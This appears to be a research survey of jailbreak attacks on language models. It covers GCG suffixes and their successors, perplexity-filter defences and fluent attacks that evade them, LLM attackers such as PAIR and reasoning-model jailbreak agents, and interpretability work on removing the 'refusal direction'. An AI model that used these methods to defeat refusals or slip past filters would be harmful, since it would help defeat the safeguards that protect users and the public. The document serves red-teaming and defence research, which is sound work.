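| A new suffix for each request | 99% | 95% | 56% | 45% |
| One suffix, held-out requests | 98% | 98% | 84% | 35% |

Two other methods, GBDA and PEZ, never produced an exact string and succeeded on at most 11% of requests in any of these tests.

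The string test compares the searches most cleanly, because it requires no judgement and a model is unlikely to produce a particular string by accident. GCG led by a wide margin on this test on both models. On requests to Vicuna, however, AutoPrompt did about as well as GCG. Zou and colleagues had given both searches the same affirmative opening as a target, so a search method from 2020 was enough to break Vicuna once it had the right target. The failures that Carlini and colleagues reported a month earlier therefore seem partly due to their choice of target, which was specific toxic phrases. The improved search made much more difference on Llama 2, which resisted better.

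Oddly, a single suffix shared by all requests worked on 84% of new ones on Llama 2, while suffixes optimised for each request worked on only 56%. Zou and colleagues don't discuss this. Perhaps a suffix that has to work on 25 requests at once can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them, but the experiment wasn't set up to test that. The shared suffix is in any case more worrying, because someone with no technical skill could copy it and add it to their own request. Zou and colleagues then tried such suffixes on closed models, with mixed success.

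### Cost and gibberish

Li and colleagues report that the original GCG needs about 256,000 model evaluations per request, which took them 49 minutes on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. *SALSA* (Rajput and Subramanyam, 2026) reports an average of about six minutes on the 13-billion-parameter version, so timings from different laboratories are hard to compare. Either way, GCG takes much more work than pasting in a role-play prompt from Reddit, unless the attacker can reuse the suffix.

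The loss contains no term for readability, so the search usually produces a jumble of word fragments, punctuation and bits of code. The jumble can also contain real words, which the model may take as part of the request. *On the Safety of Open-Sourced Large Language Models* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes a request to the model Marcoroni-7B for a script that exploited software vulnerabilities. The GCG suffix happened to include the name of the programming language Perl and the word "tutorial", and the model wrote a harmless example script for teaching Perl.

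### A low loss and a useless answer

In the Perl case the model neither refused nor helped. Zhang and colleagues measured how common this was by scoring GCG in two ways on all 520 requests in the released version of AdvBench. The first score counted replies that contained no words from a list of refusal words. The second counted replies that a separate language model judged harmful. On ChatGLM2-6B, 62.5% of replies passed the word check but only 21% were judged harmful. On Marcoroni the figures were 95% and 50%. On Vicuna slightly more replies were judged harmful (77%) than passed the word check (73%), probably because some harmful replies included disclaimers that the word check counted as refusals.

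Suffixes with a low loss can fail in at least two ways, the first of which is an ordinary refusal. *AmpleGCG* (2024) followed the candidate suffixes through a GCG run for one request to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Suffixes with a lower loss were more likely to succeed, but some with a low loss failed, and at every step many with a higher loss would have worked. In the low-loss failures, the first token of the opening had a much higher loss than the rest, and the model tended to start with an apology. Averaging the loss over the opening could hide this. If an opening has 20 tokens, the first with a probability of 0.2 and the others nearly certain, the average loss per token is only 0.08, but the model will begin some other way four times out of five.

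The second kind of failure is an answer that starts as the attacker wanted but turns out to be incomplete or unfaithful. *AdvPrefix* (2024) found that as the loss fell, refusals became rarer but these answers became more frequent, so the overall failure rate hardly changed. Gemma-2 rarely refused outright, and most of its failures were of this second kind. In the clearest test, the researchers wrote the opening into the model's reply themselves. Refusals disappeared, but incomplete and unfaithful answers were still common. A better search can't fix that, because the replies in this test already contained the whole opening.

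A high loss doesn't rule out success, either. In tests by Li and colleagues on Gemma-3-4B, AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts, scored 71.8% with an average loss of 5.74, while a faster variant of GCG got the same score with an average loss of 0.66. GCG's loss is useful for guiding a search but is a poor measure of its results.

### What the successors changed

Many researchers have since modified GCG, mostly to make it faster, improve its objective or avoid running the search for every request.

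A small model can save time by estimating the losses, so that the large model has fewer suffixes to check. In Li and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, this cut the time per request from 49 minutes to 12 but lowered the success rate from 65.5% to 56.8%. Their own method, Faster-GCG, corrects the shortlist for the error that grows with distance, makes more use of the ranking and skips suffixes it has already tried. Such repeats had made up about 6% of GCG's evaluations. Faster-GCG used an eighth as many evaluations as GCG and reached a success rate of 66.0% in seven minutes per request.

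Other work changed the goal of the search. *AdvPrefix* replaces the single fixed opening with several chosen for the particular model, selecting openings that tend to lead to a real answer and that the model is already fairly likely to use. Some models are unlikely to use the standard opening. Llama-3, for example, often begins with "Here" but rarely with "Sure". The loss in TAO, a 2026 method that Li and colleagues included in their comparison, also accounts for refusals and for whether the reply is effective.

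Learned generators are designed to reuse the results of a compute-intensive search instead of repeating it for each request. GCG keeps only the best suffix at each step, although many of the others work. *AmpleGCG* keeps them, filters out the failures and trains a language model on the rest to write suffixes for new requests. *AmpleGCG-Plus* (2024) improved this generator so that it succeeded more often in fewer attempts. Rajput and Subramanyam's SALSA uses a much smaller network, trained on 1,686 suffixes from earlier GCG runs, and doesn't take the request as input. It produces 100 suffixes in about 0.04 seconds, compared with 3.5 seconds for AmpleGCG-Plus. These times exclude the GCG runs needed to produce both generators' training data.

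*Claudini* (2026) found that AI agents, mostly by recombining published methods, could produce stronger search algorithms than the existing ones.

### Results on models from 2025 and 2026

Most of the early results come from Vicuna and Llama 2, which are now very old. The updated tests of Faster-GCG used 100 harmful requests on each of five open models released between July 2023 and February 2026. Li and colleagues gave GCG and Faster-GCG the same reduced budget. They also tested a stronger variant, Faster-GCG++, with small changes to the length and position of the added text.

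| Model | GCG | Faster-GCG | Faster-GCG++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 58.2% | 66.0% | 71.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64.5% | 67.1% | 68.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 80.6% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.7% | 54.2% | 77.6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 77.9% | 78.7% | 88.7% |

The newest of the five, Qwen3.5-4B, was among the easiest to attack, while its predecessor, Qwen3-4B, was the hardest to attack with the original GCG. So at this size, newer models weren't reliably better protected against an attack that developers had known about since 2023. All five models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, so the table doesn't show how well larger models would resist.

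The percentages are also calculated differently from those of Zou and colleagues. Two automatic judges scored each reply between 0 and 1, and the reported success rate is the average score, using the best of ten suffixes for each request. A rate of 80% could mean that 80 of 100 requests got a fully harmful answer, or that all 100 got an answer scored at 0.8.

SALSA's results look even stronger on newer models, though Rajput and Subramanyam allowed 100 suffixes per request and counted the request as a success if any one worked. SALSA reached a 100% success rate on Llama-3.2-3B, Mistral-Small-24B and Olmo-3.1-32B, none of which had supplied any of its training suffixes. Two of these models are much larger than any that Li and colleagues tested.

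Their tests on Llama-2-13B show how much this allowance matters:

| Suffixes tried per request | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 50 | 84% |
| 100 | 96% |

If every suffix had an independent 5% chance of working, 15 tries would succeed 54% of the time and 100 tries over 99%, and the measured rates are not far below that. SALSA's typical suffix is therefore weak, and its high success rate comes from generating many suffixes with almost no effort. GCG scored 22% on the same model, but with only one suffix per request. An attacker who can send 100 prompts unnoticed may not care that a single SALSA suffix usually fails, but on a service that blocks users after a few suspicious attempts, the success rate would be much closer to 5%. Rajput and Subramanyam didn't publish single-try results for the three newer models.

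## Readability and perplexity filters

The gibberish in GCG's suffixes made them easy to spot. A perplexity filter can flag them with a single pass through a language model, without interpreting the user's request and before the chat model responds. Zou and colleagues published GCG in July 2023, and by September two groups had tested such filters against it.

### What the first filters caught and missed

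In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues set their threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain request in AdvBench, so the filter let every harmful request through unless the attacker had added something odd to it. When GCG suffixes were attached, the filter flagged every prompt for four of the five chat models tested and missed 1% for the fifth. A second version, which checked the text in chunks of ten tokens, missed none.

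The plain filter also flagged an average of 6% of harmless instructions from the AlpacaEval test set, and the chunked filter flagged 9%. The rates ranged from about 2.5% to 16%, depending on the model that computed the perplexity. Jain and colleagues called filtering on its own "heavy-handed", since no service could accept dropping one harmless query in ten. They thought it was more useful for triggering other defences or finding malicious users.

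Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, measured the perplexity of prompts with GPT-2 instead of the model under attack. They used 50 hours of GPU time to generate 1,407 prompts with GCG and compared them with about 175,000 ordinary ones. Every prompt with a genuine GCG suffix scored above 200, and nearly 90% of the GCG prompts scored above 1,000. Some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher still. Many of these were very short, such as a word or two from the middle of a conversation. Code, mathematics, misspellings and languages other than English also raised the score.

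Length separates GCG prompts from the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity, because a GCG suffix makes a prompt long and those ordinary prompts are short. Alon and Kamfonas trained a small classifier on perplexity and length together, and it flagged 355 of the 369 GCG prompts in the test set (96.2%). Ten of the 14 it missed still had the row of exclamation marks from which GCG starts its search, which doesn't work as an attack. The published scores imply about one false alarm among some 26,000 ordinary prompts. However, those prompts came from the same datasets as the training examples, and real traffic would probably be more varied.

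The classifier flagged none of the 23 hand-written jailbreaks in the test set. Their perplexity and length were similar to those of other long English prompts.

### Averages and windows

A filter can average over the whole prompt or look at one stretch at a time, and the choice makes a large difference on long prompts. Take a prompt with 200 fluent tokens followed by a suffix of 20 odd ones. Suppose each fluent token has a negative log-probability of 2.5 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), which means a probability of about 8%, and each odd token has 9 nats, or about one chance in 8,100. The perplexity of the whole prompt is

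$$\exp\Big(\frac{200 \times 2.5 + 20 \times 9}{220}\Big) = \exp(3.09) \approx 22.$$

Without the suffix it would be 12. A score of 22 is unremarkable, not far above the 16 to 19 that Hugging Face measured for Wikipedia text. A sliding window of ten tokens moves along the prompt and reports the worst stretch it finds. Once the window lies entirely inside the suffix, it reads

$$\exp(9) \approx 8{,}100.$$

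AdvBench requests are short, which made suffixes easy for the averaging filter to detect in 2023. With only 15 fluent tokens before the same suffix, the average is about 500. A long story or role-play before the suffix would hide it much better.

A windowed filter reacts to any odd stretch of text, so one web address or line of code can make it reject a long, otherwise ordinary prompt. The result also depends on the window's width. If the suffix had only five odd tokens, the worst ten-token window would be half fluent text and its perplexity would be about 314.

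Later filters mostly vary these choices. *LatentBreak* (2025), which presents an attack guided by hidden states, compares three detectors. One averages perplexity over the whole prompt using the attacked model. The other two measure it over a window, one using the attacked model and the other using a different model. Some models are worse than others at detecting a local rise in perplexity. *Token-Level Adversarial Prompt Detection Based on Perplexity Measures and Contextual Information* scores individual tokens and takes their neighbours into account.

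These filters don't help much when the attack is fluent. Google tried a perplexity filter on Gemini against malicious instructions hidden in emails, a form of prompt injection. According to *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the filter worked extremely well on an attack that produced gibberish but poorly on one that produced readable text. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) tested BEAST, an automatic attack, on the model Qwen2.5. BEAST raised the prompt's maximum perplexity in only 2 of 21 examples and its average perplexity in 9. Perplexity varied so much among ordinary prompts that any threshold would have produced many errors. The paper recommends perplexity filtering only alongside other defences. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) likewise judges it inadequate as a primary defence against malicious documents planted for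 AI search systems to retrieve.

### Making the search fluent

An attacker who knows about the filter can look for a suffix that satisfies it. Jain and colleagues tried the obvious version themselves, adding a fluency term to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ppl}}$$

The first term rewards the agreeing opening, the second rewards low perplexity, and $\alpha$ sets the balance. GCG could not achieve both at once. As $\alpha$ rose, the success rate soon fell below that of plain requests with no attack. At the highest $\alpha$ where the attack still worked, the suffixes almost always passed the averaging filter, but only about a fifth passed the windowed one. Using a shorter suffix raised the success rate from 32% to 52% and the share that passed the windowed filter from 17% to 32%.

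Jain and colleagues blamed weak methods for searching over text and the heavy computation they require, and left open whether better methods would appear.

The attack in *Semantic Representation Attack against Aligned Large Language Models* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2025) builds the added text one token at a time, considering only tokens to which the model already assigns a high probability in context. It also counts any reply that carries the harmful meaning as a success, instead of aiming for one fixed opening. With 15 seconds of computation per request, it succeeded on 95.8% of requests to Vicuna-7B, with or without a perplexity filter. In the same time, GCG succeeded on 43.9% without the filter and 1.0% with it. GCG normally gets far more than 15 seconds, but more time didn't help it against the filter. After a minute, its success rate without the filter had risen to 73.7%, but its average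 perplexity had risen from about 750 to 6,600, and none of its suffixes passed the filter.

The new method averaged a success rate of 89.4% over 18 open models, with a much larger search budget. But plain requests already succeeded 43% of the time, and one of the models, Zephyr, has almost no safety training. On Llama 2, which is more resistant, the method succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 46% for GCG. The new method also needs token probabilities from the target model, which many closed services don't provide.

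AdvPrompter trains a language model in advance to write readable suffixes. *LIAR* (Beetham, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) compared it with two search methods and with a much cruder method of its own. LIAR uses the small model GPT-2, with no extra training, to continue the harmful request many times, and tries each continuation on the target.

| Attack | Vicuna-7B, one try | Vicuna-7B, 100 tries | Llama 2-7B, one try | Llama 2-7B, 100 tries | Perplexity (Vicuna) | Time to first prompt |
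|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 99.1% | – | 23.7% | – | 92,471 | 16 minutes |
| AutoDAN | 92.7% | – | 20.9% | – | 83 | 15 minutes |
| AdvPrompter | 26.9% | 99.0% | 1.0% | – | 12 | 22 hours, nearly all training |
| LIAR | 12.6% | 97.1% | 0.7% | 3.9% | 2 | 37 seconds |

On Vicuna, a fluent attack that usually fails can still succeed through many attempts, as SALSA did with gibberish. On Llama 2, more attempts hardly helped. LIAR's success rates also come from a lenient test that looks for words of refusal in roughly the first 30 tokens of each reply.

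### Evolving and translating prompts

AutoDAN approaches the problem from the opposite end. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, start with a hand-written jailbreak that is already fluent and breed variants of it. The program scores each variant with the same loss as GCG, keeps the best ones, recombines their sentences and has a language model reword them. (A different method from 2023, also called AutoDAN, adds a readability term to a gradient search instead.)

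| Attack | Success, Vicuna-7B | Perplexity | Success, Llama 2-7B | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written DAN prompt | 34% | 23 | 3% | 23 |
| GCG | 88% | 1,532 | 43% | 1,028 |
| AutoDAN | 92% | 46 | 66% | 54 |

A perplexity filter left AutoDAN's results unchanged, while GCG's success rate fell to 35% on Vicuna and to zero on Llama 2. Each AutoDAN prompt took about 12 minutes to generate on a high-end GPU, compared with 15 for GCG. Liu and colleagues ran Llama 2 without a system prompt, the standing instructions a developer puts ahead of the conversation. They acknowledge that AutoDAN does poorly when Llama 2 has a robust system prompt.

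Perplexities from different papers are rarely comparable. GCG's perplexity on Vicuna is 1,532 here and 92,471 in the previous table. Beetham and colleagues scored only the suffix, given the request before it, whereas Liu and colleagues reported a GPT-2 score for the jailbreak prompt.

A third approach starts with a gibberish suffix and revises it. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Deciphering the Chaos*, noticed that these suffixes often carry some meaning. One contained a fragment about explaining Scotland, and the model opened its reply by promising the harmful answer followed by an explanation of Scotland. The suffix may have worked partly by drawing the model's attention to a harmless second task. Another suffix contained fragments that set a tone and format, which the model adopted.

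One method has an ordinary language model interpret a suffix and then rewrite the whole prompt as a paragraph of prose. This lowered the prompts' average perplexity from about 2,000 to 14. With at most ten queries per request, the rewritten prompts succeeded 81.8% of the time on seven closed models from the GPT and Claude 3 families. Against Llama 2, they succeeded on more than 90% of AdvBench requests. The rewriting needs no training and no feedback from the target, but someone still has to run the gradient search that produces the suffix.

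### Language models as attackers

PAIR and TAP do not use a suffix. In PAIR, an attacking language model writes a prompt and revises it based on the target's reply. TAP explores several lines of revision at once, as branches of a tree. In tests by Lian and colleagues on 18 open models, PAIR averaged 62% and TAP 68%, about the same as GCG's 70% and AutoDAN's 72%.

PAIR's revisions seem to matter less than its design suggests. Beetham and colleagues reran PAIR against GPT-3.5 with 90 prompts per request. It eventually succeeded on 98.8% of requests when the attacker made 30 attempts and revised each over three rounds, and on 92.7% when the attacker made 90 separate attempts without revision. In each setup, about 7% of individual prompts worked, so most of PAIR's success came from trying many times.

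The attacking model matters more. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) gave four reasoning models a system prompt with instructions to jailbreak another model, and left them to hold ten-turn conversations with nine targets. They used 70 harmful requests and counted a success only when the reply got the top score for harm, reserved for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. When the targets received the same requests directly, their replies got that score at most 4% of the time.

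The headline result is 97%, but it means that 68 of the 70 requests succeeded for at least one pairing of attacker and target. The separate figures are more informative:

| Attacker | Requests that succeeded on at least one target | Target | Requests that succeeded for at least one attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | DeepSeek-V3 | 90% |
| Grok 3 Mini | 87% | GPT-4o | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71% | o4-mini | 34% |
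| Qwen3 235B | 13% | Claude 4 Sonnet | 3% |

Qwen3 often failed because it announced its tactics to the target, or lost track of its role and started trying to prevent the jailbreak. The more successful attackers relied on methods that jailbreak writers in 2022 would have recognised. They used flattery and rapport in 85% of their messages and an educational or research pretext in 69%, and showed little invention beyond the strategies in their instructions. Hagendorff and colleagues argue that the attack makes jailbreaking cheap and accessible to non-experts.

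All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) give a reason to expect the pattern to continue in later models. They tested more than 600 pairs of attackers and targets, and found that more capable models were better attackers, but that success dropped sharply when the target was more capable than the attacker. More successful attackers also tended to score higher on the social-science parts of a standard knowledge test. If this holds, we can infer little about a PAIR-style attack with a new model from results with an old one.

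### One filter for every attack

By 2024 many papers reported low perplexity as an advantage, but each measured it in its own way. Boreiko and colleagues wanted to compare attacks under one fixed rule. They objected to basing that rule on a language model because scores from different models aren't comparable and it's hard to see why a particular text scored badly.

Their filter uses a bigram model, which predicts each token from the one before it by counting:

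$$p(b \mid a) = \frac{\text{number of times } b \text{ follows } a}{\text{number of times } a \text{ occurs}}$$

The counts come from a trillion tokens of text. If a prompt fails the filter, an analyst can look up the pairs responsible and see where they normally occur. Successful attacks relied on pairs that were rare or absent in real text, including some typical of Reddit or computer code.

Boreiko and colleagues set the threshold so that 99.9% of ordinary text would pass, which gives far fewer false alarms than in the 2023 tests. On a service that receives a million harmless prompts a day, this filter would wrongly flag 1,000 of them, while the earlier windowed filter, with its 9% false alarm rate, would flag 90,000. They then adapted the attacks to search for prompts that pass the filter, and ran them on ten models.

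| Attack | Average success, no filter | Average success, adapted to the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search with a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| GCG | 28% | 24% |
| PAIR | 13% | 13% |

When the attacks had to pass the filter, GCG's success rate fell by four percentage points and the random search's by seven. PAIR's did not fall, as expected since it already writes prose, but it was still the weakest of the three. In 2023, requiring fluent text had made GCG ineffective. GCG probably did better this time partly because the requirement was milder. A filter that blocks almost no ordinary users has to allow some odd text, and a bigram model accounts only for neighbouring tokens.

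This counts against the common view that readable attacks are stronger. For example, Liu and colleagues suggested that meaningful prompts transfer better between models because they aren't tailored to one model's gradients. Prompts that AutoDAN built on Llama 2 worked on Vicuna 70% of the time, compared with 13% for GCG's. But AutoDAN starts from a hand-written prompt that already worked on Vicuna 34% of the time without optimisation, so its advantage may owe as much to that starting prompt as to readability.

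*Deciphering the Chaos* offers a fairer test because it compares suffixes before and after translation. With one translator model, the prose versions beat the garbled ones by 45.5 percentage points on GPT models that weren't used to build them. Some of that gain may come from having ten translations of each prompt to try, but it is still decent evidence that prose helps an attack transfer to another model. Boreiko and colleagues tested attacks against the model they were designed for and found that prose gave no advantage.

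Their ranking has weak points. The random search places the request inside a fixed template written by a person, so an unknown part of its 82% is due to readable prose rather than gibberish. PAIR's attacker was Mixtral, an open model from 2023, and the results of Hagendorff and colleagues suggest that a poor attacker can greatly weaken this kind of method. Comparing PAIR with GCG is cleaner than comparing it with random search, but GCG's lead over PAIR, 24% to 13%, could easily reverse with a better attacker. Lian and colleagues tested a different and generally weaker set of models and found the two only eight points apart.

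Readability probably helps mainly by getting prompts past filters, though it also seems to help them transfer to other models. Neither benefit makes a readable prompt better at overcoming a refusal in the model it was built for.

### Fluent, readable and faithful

Researchers often treat perplexity as a measure of readability. The survey *Jailbreak Attacks and Defenses Against Large Language Models* (2024) defines it as a metric for the "readability and fluency" of a jailbreak. More readable text usually has lower perplexity, but perplexity only measures how predictable the tokens are. Alon and Kamfonas found prompts ending in a row of exclamation marks that scored below 18, lower than the DAN prompt in the table above, because after a few exclamation marks another one is easy to predict. LIAR's score of 2 is far below that of ordinary prose, so lowering perplexity doesn't necessarily make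 a text more like what people write.

Nonsense passes a bigram filter even more easily. Every pair of neighbouring words in "the end of the first time in the world is a lot" is common, but the sentence means nothing. A GCG suffix that passes such a filter is made of plausible pairs, though a person may still be unable to read it.

Whether people can read a prompt may not matter to the attacker. Jain and colleagues pointed out that nobody checks a language model's inputs by eye, so attackers gain little by making an attack look innocent to people. Where people do check, they notice different things from a perplexity filter. A DAN prompt would pass most perplexity filters, but anyone who had seen one before would recognise it at once. *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied attacks on language models that grade other models' answers, and asked 16 annotators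 to pick out the manipulated answers. They caught 95% to 100% of the answers with stock phrases inserted. They flagged 14% of the answers from a subtler attack that steered how the answer was written, barely more than the 12% of untouched answers they flagged by mistake.

Perplexity doesn't measure whether an edit preserves a sentence's meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives an example scored by GPT-2, in which "This film is good" has a perplexity of 137. "This film is bad" means the opposite but still has a fairly low perplexity of 237, while the misspelled "This film is goodd" keeps the original meaning and scores 1,045.

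Attacks that rewrite the request can change what it asks for. GCG keeps the original words and adds to them, although the additions can also change the task, as with the Perl tutorial. PAIR may reword everything, and Beetham and colleagues note that nothing guarantees the new prompt keeps the original intent. Their own method has a milder version of this problem, since a long continuation can drift to another subject. A fluent prompt that has become a harmless question will pass the filter and get an answer, and a judge that checks only for refusals will count it as a jailbreak.

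## Refusal inside the model

A role-play about an AI without rules and a jumble of word fragments look very different, but either can stop the same model from refusing. Researchers with the model's weights can check whether the two also have similar effects on its hidden states. They first have to find how those states differ between refusing and answering.

### Comparing average states

The usual method is to run the model on harmful and harmless requests, record its hidden states, and subtract one average from the other. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, used 128 requests of each kind. If $h(x)$ is the hidden state for prompt $x$ at a given layer and token position, the difference is

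$$r = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{x \in A} h(x) \;-\; \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{x \in B} h(x),$$

where $A$ contains the harmful requests and $B$ the harmless ones. They read the states at the template markers between the user's message and the reply. By then the model has processed the whole request but has not started to answer.

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, with a harmful average of (4, 5) and a harmless average of (1, 1). Then $r$ is (3, 4), and scaling it to length 1 gives the direction $\hat r$ = (0.6, 0.8). A request whose state is (5, 5) has a component of 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 7 along that direction.

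Finding such a vector proves little by itself. If the harmful requests happened to be shorter, or to mention chemistry more often, $r$ would reflect that too. Even a direction that separated the two groups perfectly might be a by-product that the rest of the model ignores. To test for cause, researchers keep the prompt fixed, change only the component along $\hat r$ while the model runs, and see whether the reply changes. They can remove the component or add $r$:

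$$h' = h - (\hat r^{\top} h)\,\hat r \qquad\text{or}\qquad h' = h + r.$$

In the example, removal turns (5, 5) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along $\hat r$. Adding $r$ to the harmless average gives the harmful average. If removal stops refusals, the model needs that component to refuse, and if addition makes it refuse harmless requests, the component is enough to cause a refusal. Any large disturbance might change a reply, so *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) includes a random vector of the same length as a control when it applies similar interventions to jailbreak prompts. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) still finds the direction by subtracting averages, and checks it with both addition and removal.

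### Thirteen models

Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed a candidate vector at every layer and marker position. They kept the vector that was best at both stopping and causing refusals on a separate set of prompts while changing little else.

Before the intervention, the models refused nearly all of 100 new harmful requests. With the chosen direction removed at every layer, they refused far fewer and often wrote harmful answers. Adding a vector in that direction made the models refuse harmless requests. When asked for three health benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B refused, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

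Removing the refusal direction did little other damage. On tests of general knowledge, science questions and mathematics, most models scored about as well as before. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points for the largest model in each family. Arditi and colleagues suggest that these scores fell because the test's questions about stereotypes and conspiracy theories are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss.

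One result doesn't fit well with the idea that a single direction controls all refusal. On 159 further requests to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, removing the direction gave an attack success rate of 79.9% with no system prompt, but only 22.6% with the default one. For the 70-billion-parameter version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. The Qwen models showed no such gap. Llama 2's system prompt contains explicit safety rules, though further tests suggested that its wording didn't fully explain the difference. Llama 2 can apparently still refuse by some other means after this direction is removed.

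Removing a direction alters the model itself, so it isn't a jailbreak in the strict sense. Someone who can only write prompts has to produce a similar effect through the text.

### How suffixes displace the request

Arditi and colleagues tested whether an adversarial suffix suppresses the refusal direction. They ran Qwen 1.8B on 128 harmful requests in three forms: alone, with a working adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They then measured how closely the hidden state just before the reply aligned with the refusal direction. The harmful requests alone scored high, and adding a random suffix barely changed the score. Adding the adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level of harmless requests.

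Arditi and colleagues traced part of the drop to attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally drew on the words of the harmful request. When the adversarial suffix was present, they drew on the suffix instead and contributed much less to refusal. But this analysis covers one small model and one suffix, and Arditi and colleagues say it doesn't give a comprehensive account of how suffixes work.

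In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) optimised 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma 2 2B, each on a single request, and tested them on 741 requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the best worked on 20% to 60%.

They first looked for how a suffix takes effect. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the template markers just before the reply, the attacks consistently failed, but blocking it to other parts of the text only occasionally made them fail. Copying what attention had added at those markers from a successful attack into a failed one usually made the failed attack work.

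To test whether blocking this route worked only by preventing the agreeing opening that GCG aims for, Ben-Tov and colleagues wrote that opening into the reply themselves. For most suffixes, blocking the route still defeated more than 60% of attacks, so the suffixes were doing more than producing the opening.

To measure how far a suffix dominates the last position before the reply, let $y$ be everything attention adds there at a given layer and $y_S$ the part that comes from the suffix. The dominance score is

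$$D_S = \frac{\langle y_S,\, y\rangle}{\lVert y\rVert^2}.$$

The scores of all parts of the prompt sum to 1. For example, if $y$ is (10, 0), the suffix contributes (9, 3) and the request contributes (1, −3), then the suffix scores 0.9 and the request scores 0.1.

GCG suffixes scored about 1.5 times as high as the other kinds of added text, including a hand-written instruction to agree and cooperate. Among 350 GCG suffixes, the more dominant ones tended to work on more requests, with a rank correlation of 0.55. The relationship held even among prompts the model had refused, so high dominance isn't just a consequence of success.

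Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the effect by taking the strongest 1% of attention contributions from the user's text to those markers and shrinking them to a tenth of their size. On a set of attacks that had worked about 60% of the time, the success rate fell to 9% for Gemma 2, 16% for Qwen2.5 and 24% for Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by at most 2.2 percentage points. They also used the same finding to make GCG's suffixes work on more requests.

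Together, the two studies suggest that the heads that normally pick up the harmful words and push the model towards refusal pick up the suffix instead. The evidence for this is incomplete because the dominance score measures the size of the suffix's contribution, not whether it points towards or away from refusal.

### Harmfulness and refusal

Arditi and colleagues called their vector a refusal direction because of what it did, and acknowledged that it might represent something else, such as harm or danger. Their method can't distinguish these possibilities. The harmful requests in the comparison were also the ones the model refused, so the difference between the averages reflects both the content of the requests and the model's refusal.

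Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, argue that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether to refuse it. They took a harmfulness direction from the last token of the request and a refusal direction from the markers after it. Adding the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful, while adding the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm. If they are right, a jailbreak could make a model answer a request that it still represents as harmful. *Minionese* (2026) also draws this possibility from their work.

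Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, reached a similar view by another method. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each hidden state as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set. Yeo and colleagues looked for features that affected refusal across seven kinds of harmful request. They treated the features that appeared for all seven as refusal features and those that appeared for only some as harm features.

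Suppressing the harm features reduced activity in the refusal features by 48% in Gemma 2 2B and 51% in Llama 3.1 8B. Suppressing random feature sets 100 times as large reduced it by only 5% and 19%. This is good evidence that the harm features help drive the refusal features, though the labels depend on the assumption that whatever all seven categories share is refusal. It could also include a general sense of harm.

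Two studies disagree about how separate harm and refusal are inside a model. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) compares the usual direction, computed from harmful and harmless prompts, with one computed from harmful prompts that the model refused and harmful prompts that it answered. The two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.69 and 0.86 in five models, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026), which studies attacks that write the start of the model's reply, reports a similarity of 0.06 between the harm direction and one for the decision to refuse or comply.

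The choice of prompts could explain much of the gap. Harmful prompts that a model answers are probably milder on average than those it refuses, so the second direction in *Behavior Beyond Text* may still contain a difference in harm. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* held harm fixed, so it is the cleaner test of whether the directions are separate. But its decision direction was weak. Given one refused and one answered case, it would rank them correctly about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The best single direction at any layer reached 73%. Adding the decision direction under a strong attack never restored a refusal, and none of the small sets of attention heads or other components tested carried refusal by itself.

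### One direction or several

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the idea of a single refusal direction more directly. They used gradients, rather than subtracting averages, to search for vectors that cause refusals when added, stop them when removed, and leave answers to harmless requests unchanged. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, removing these vectors stopped refusals about as well as removing the original kind, and the average drop in TruthfulQA scores was 40% smaller.

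The search found more than one such vector. Some sets formed a cone, meaning that any mixture of the vectors with positive weights also controlled refusal. Vectors at right angles aren't necessarily separate mechanisms, because removing one at an early layer can change another at a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for vectors that didn't change when the others were removed, and found several.

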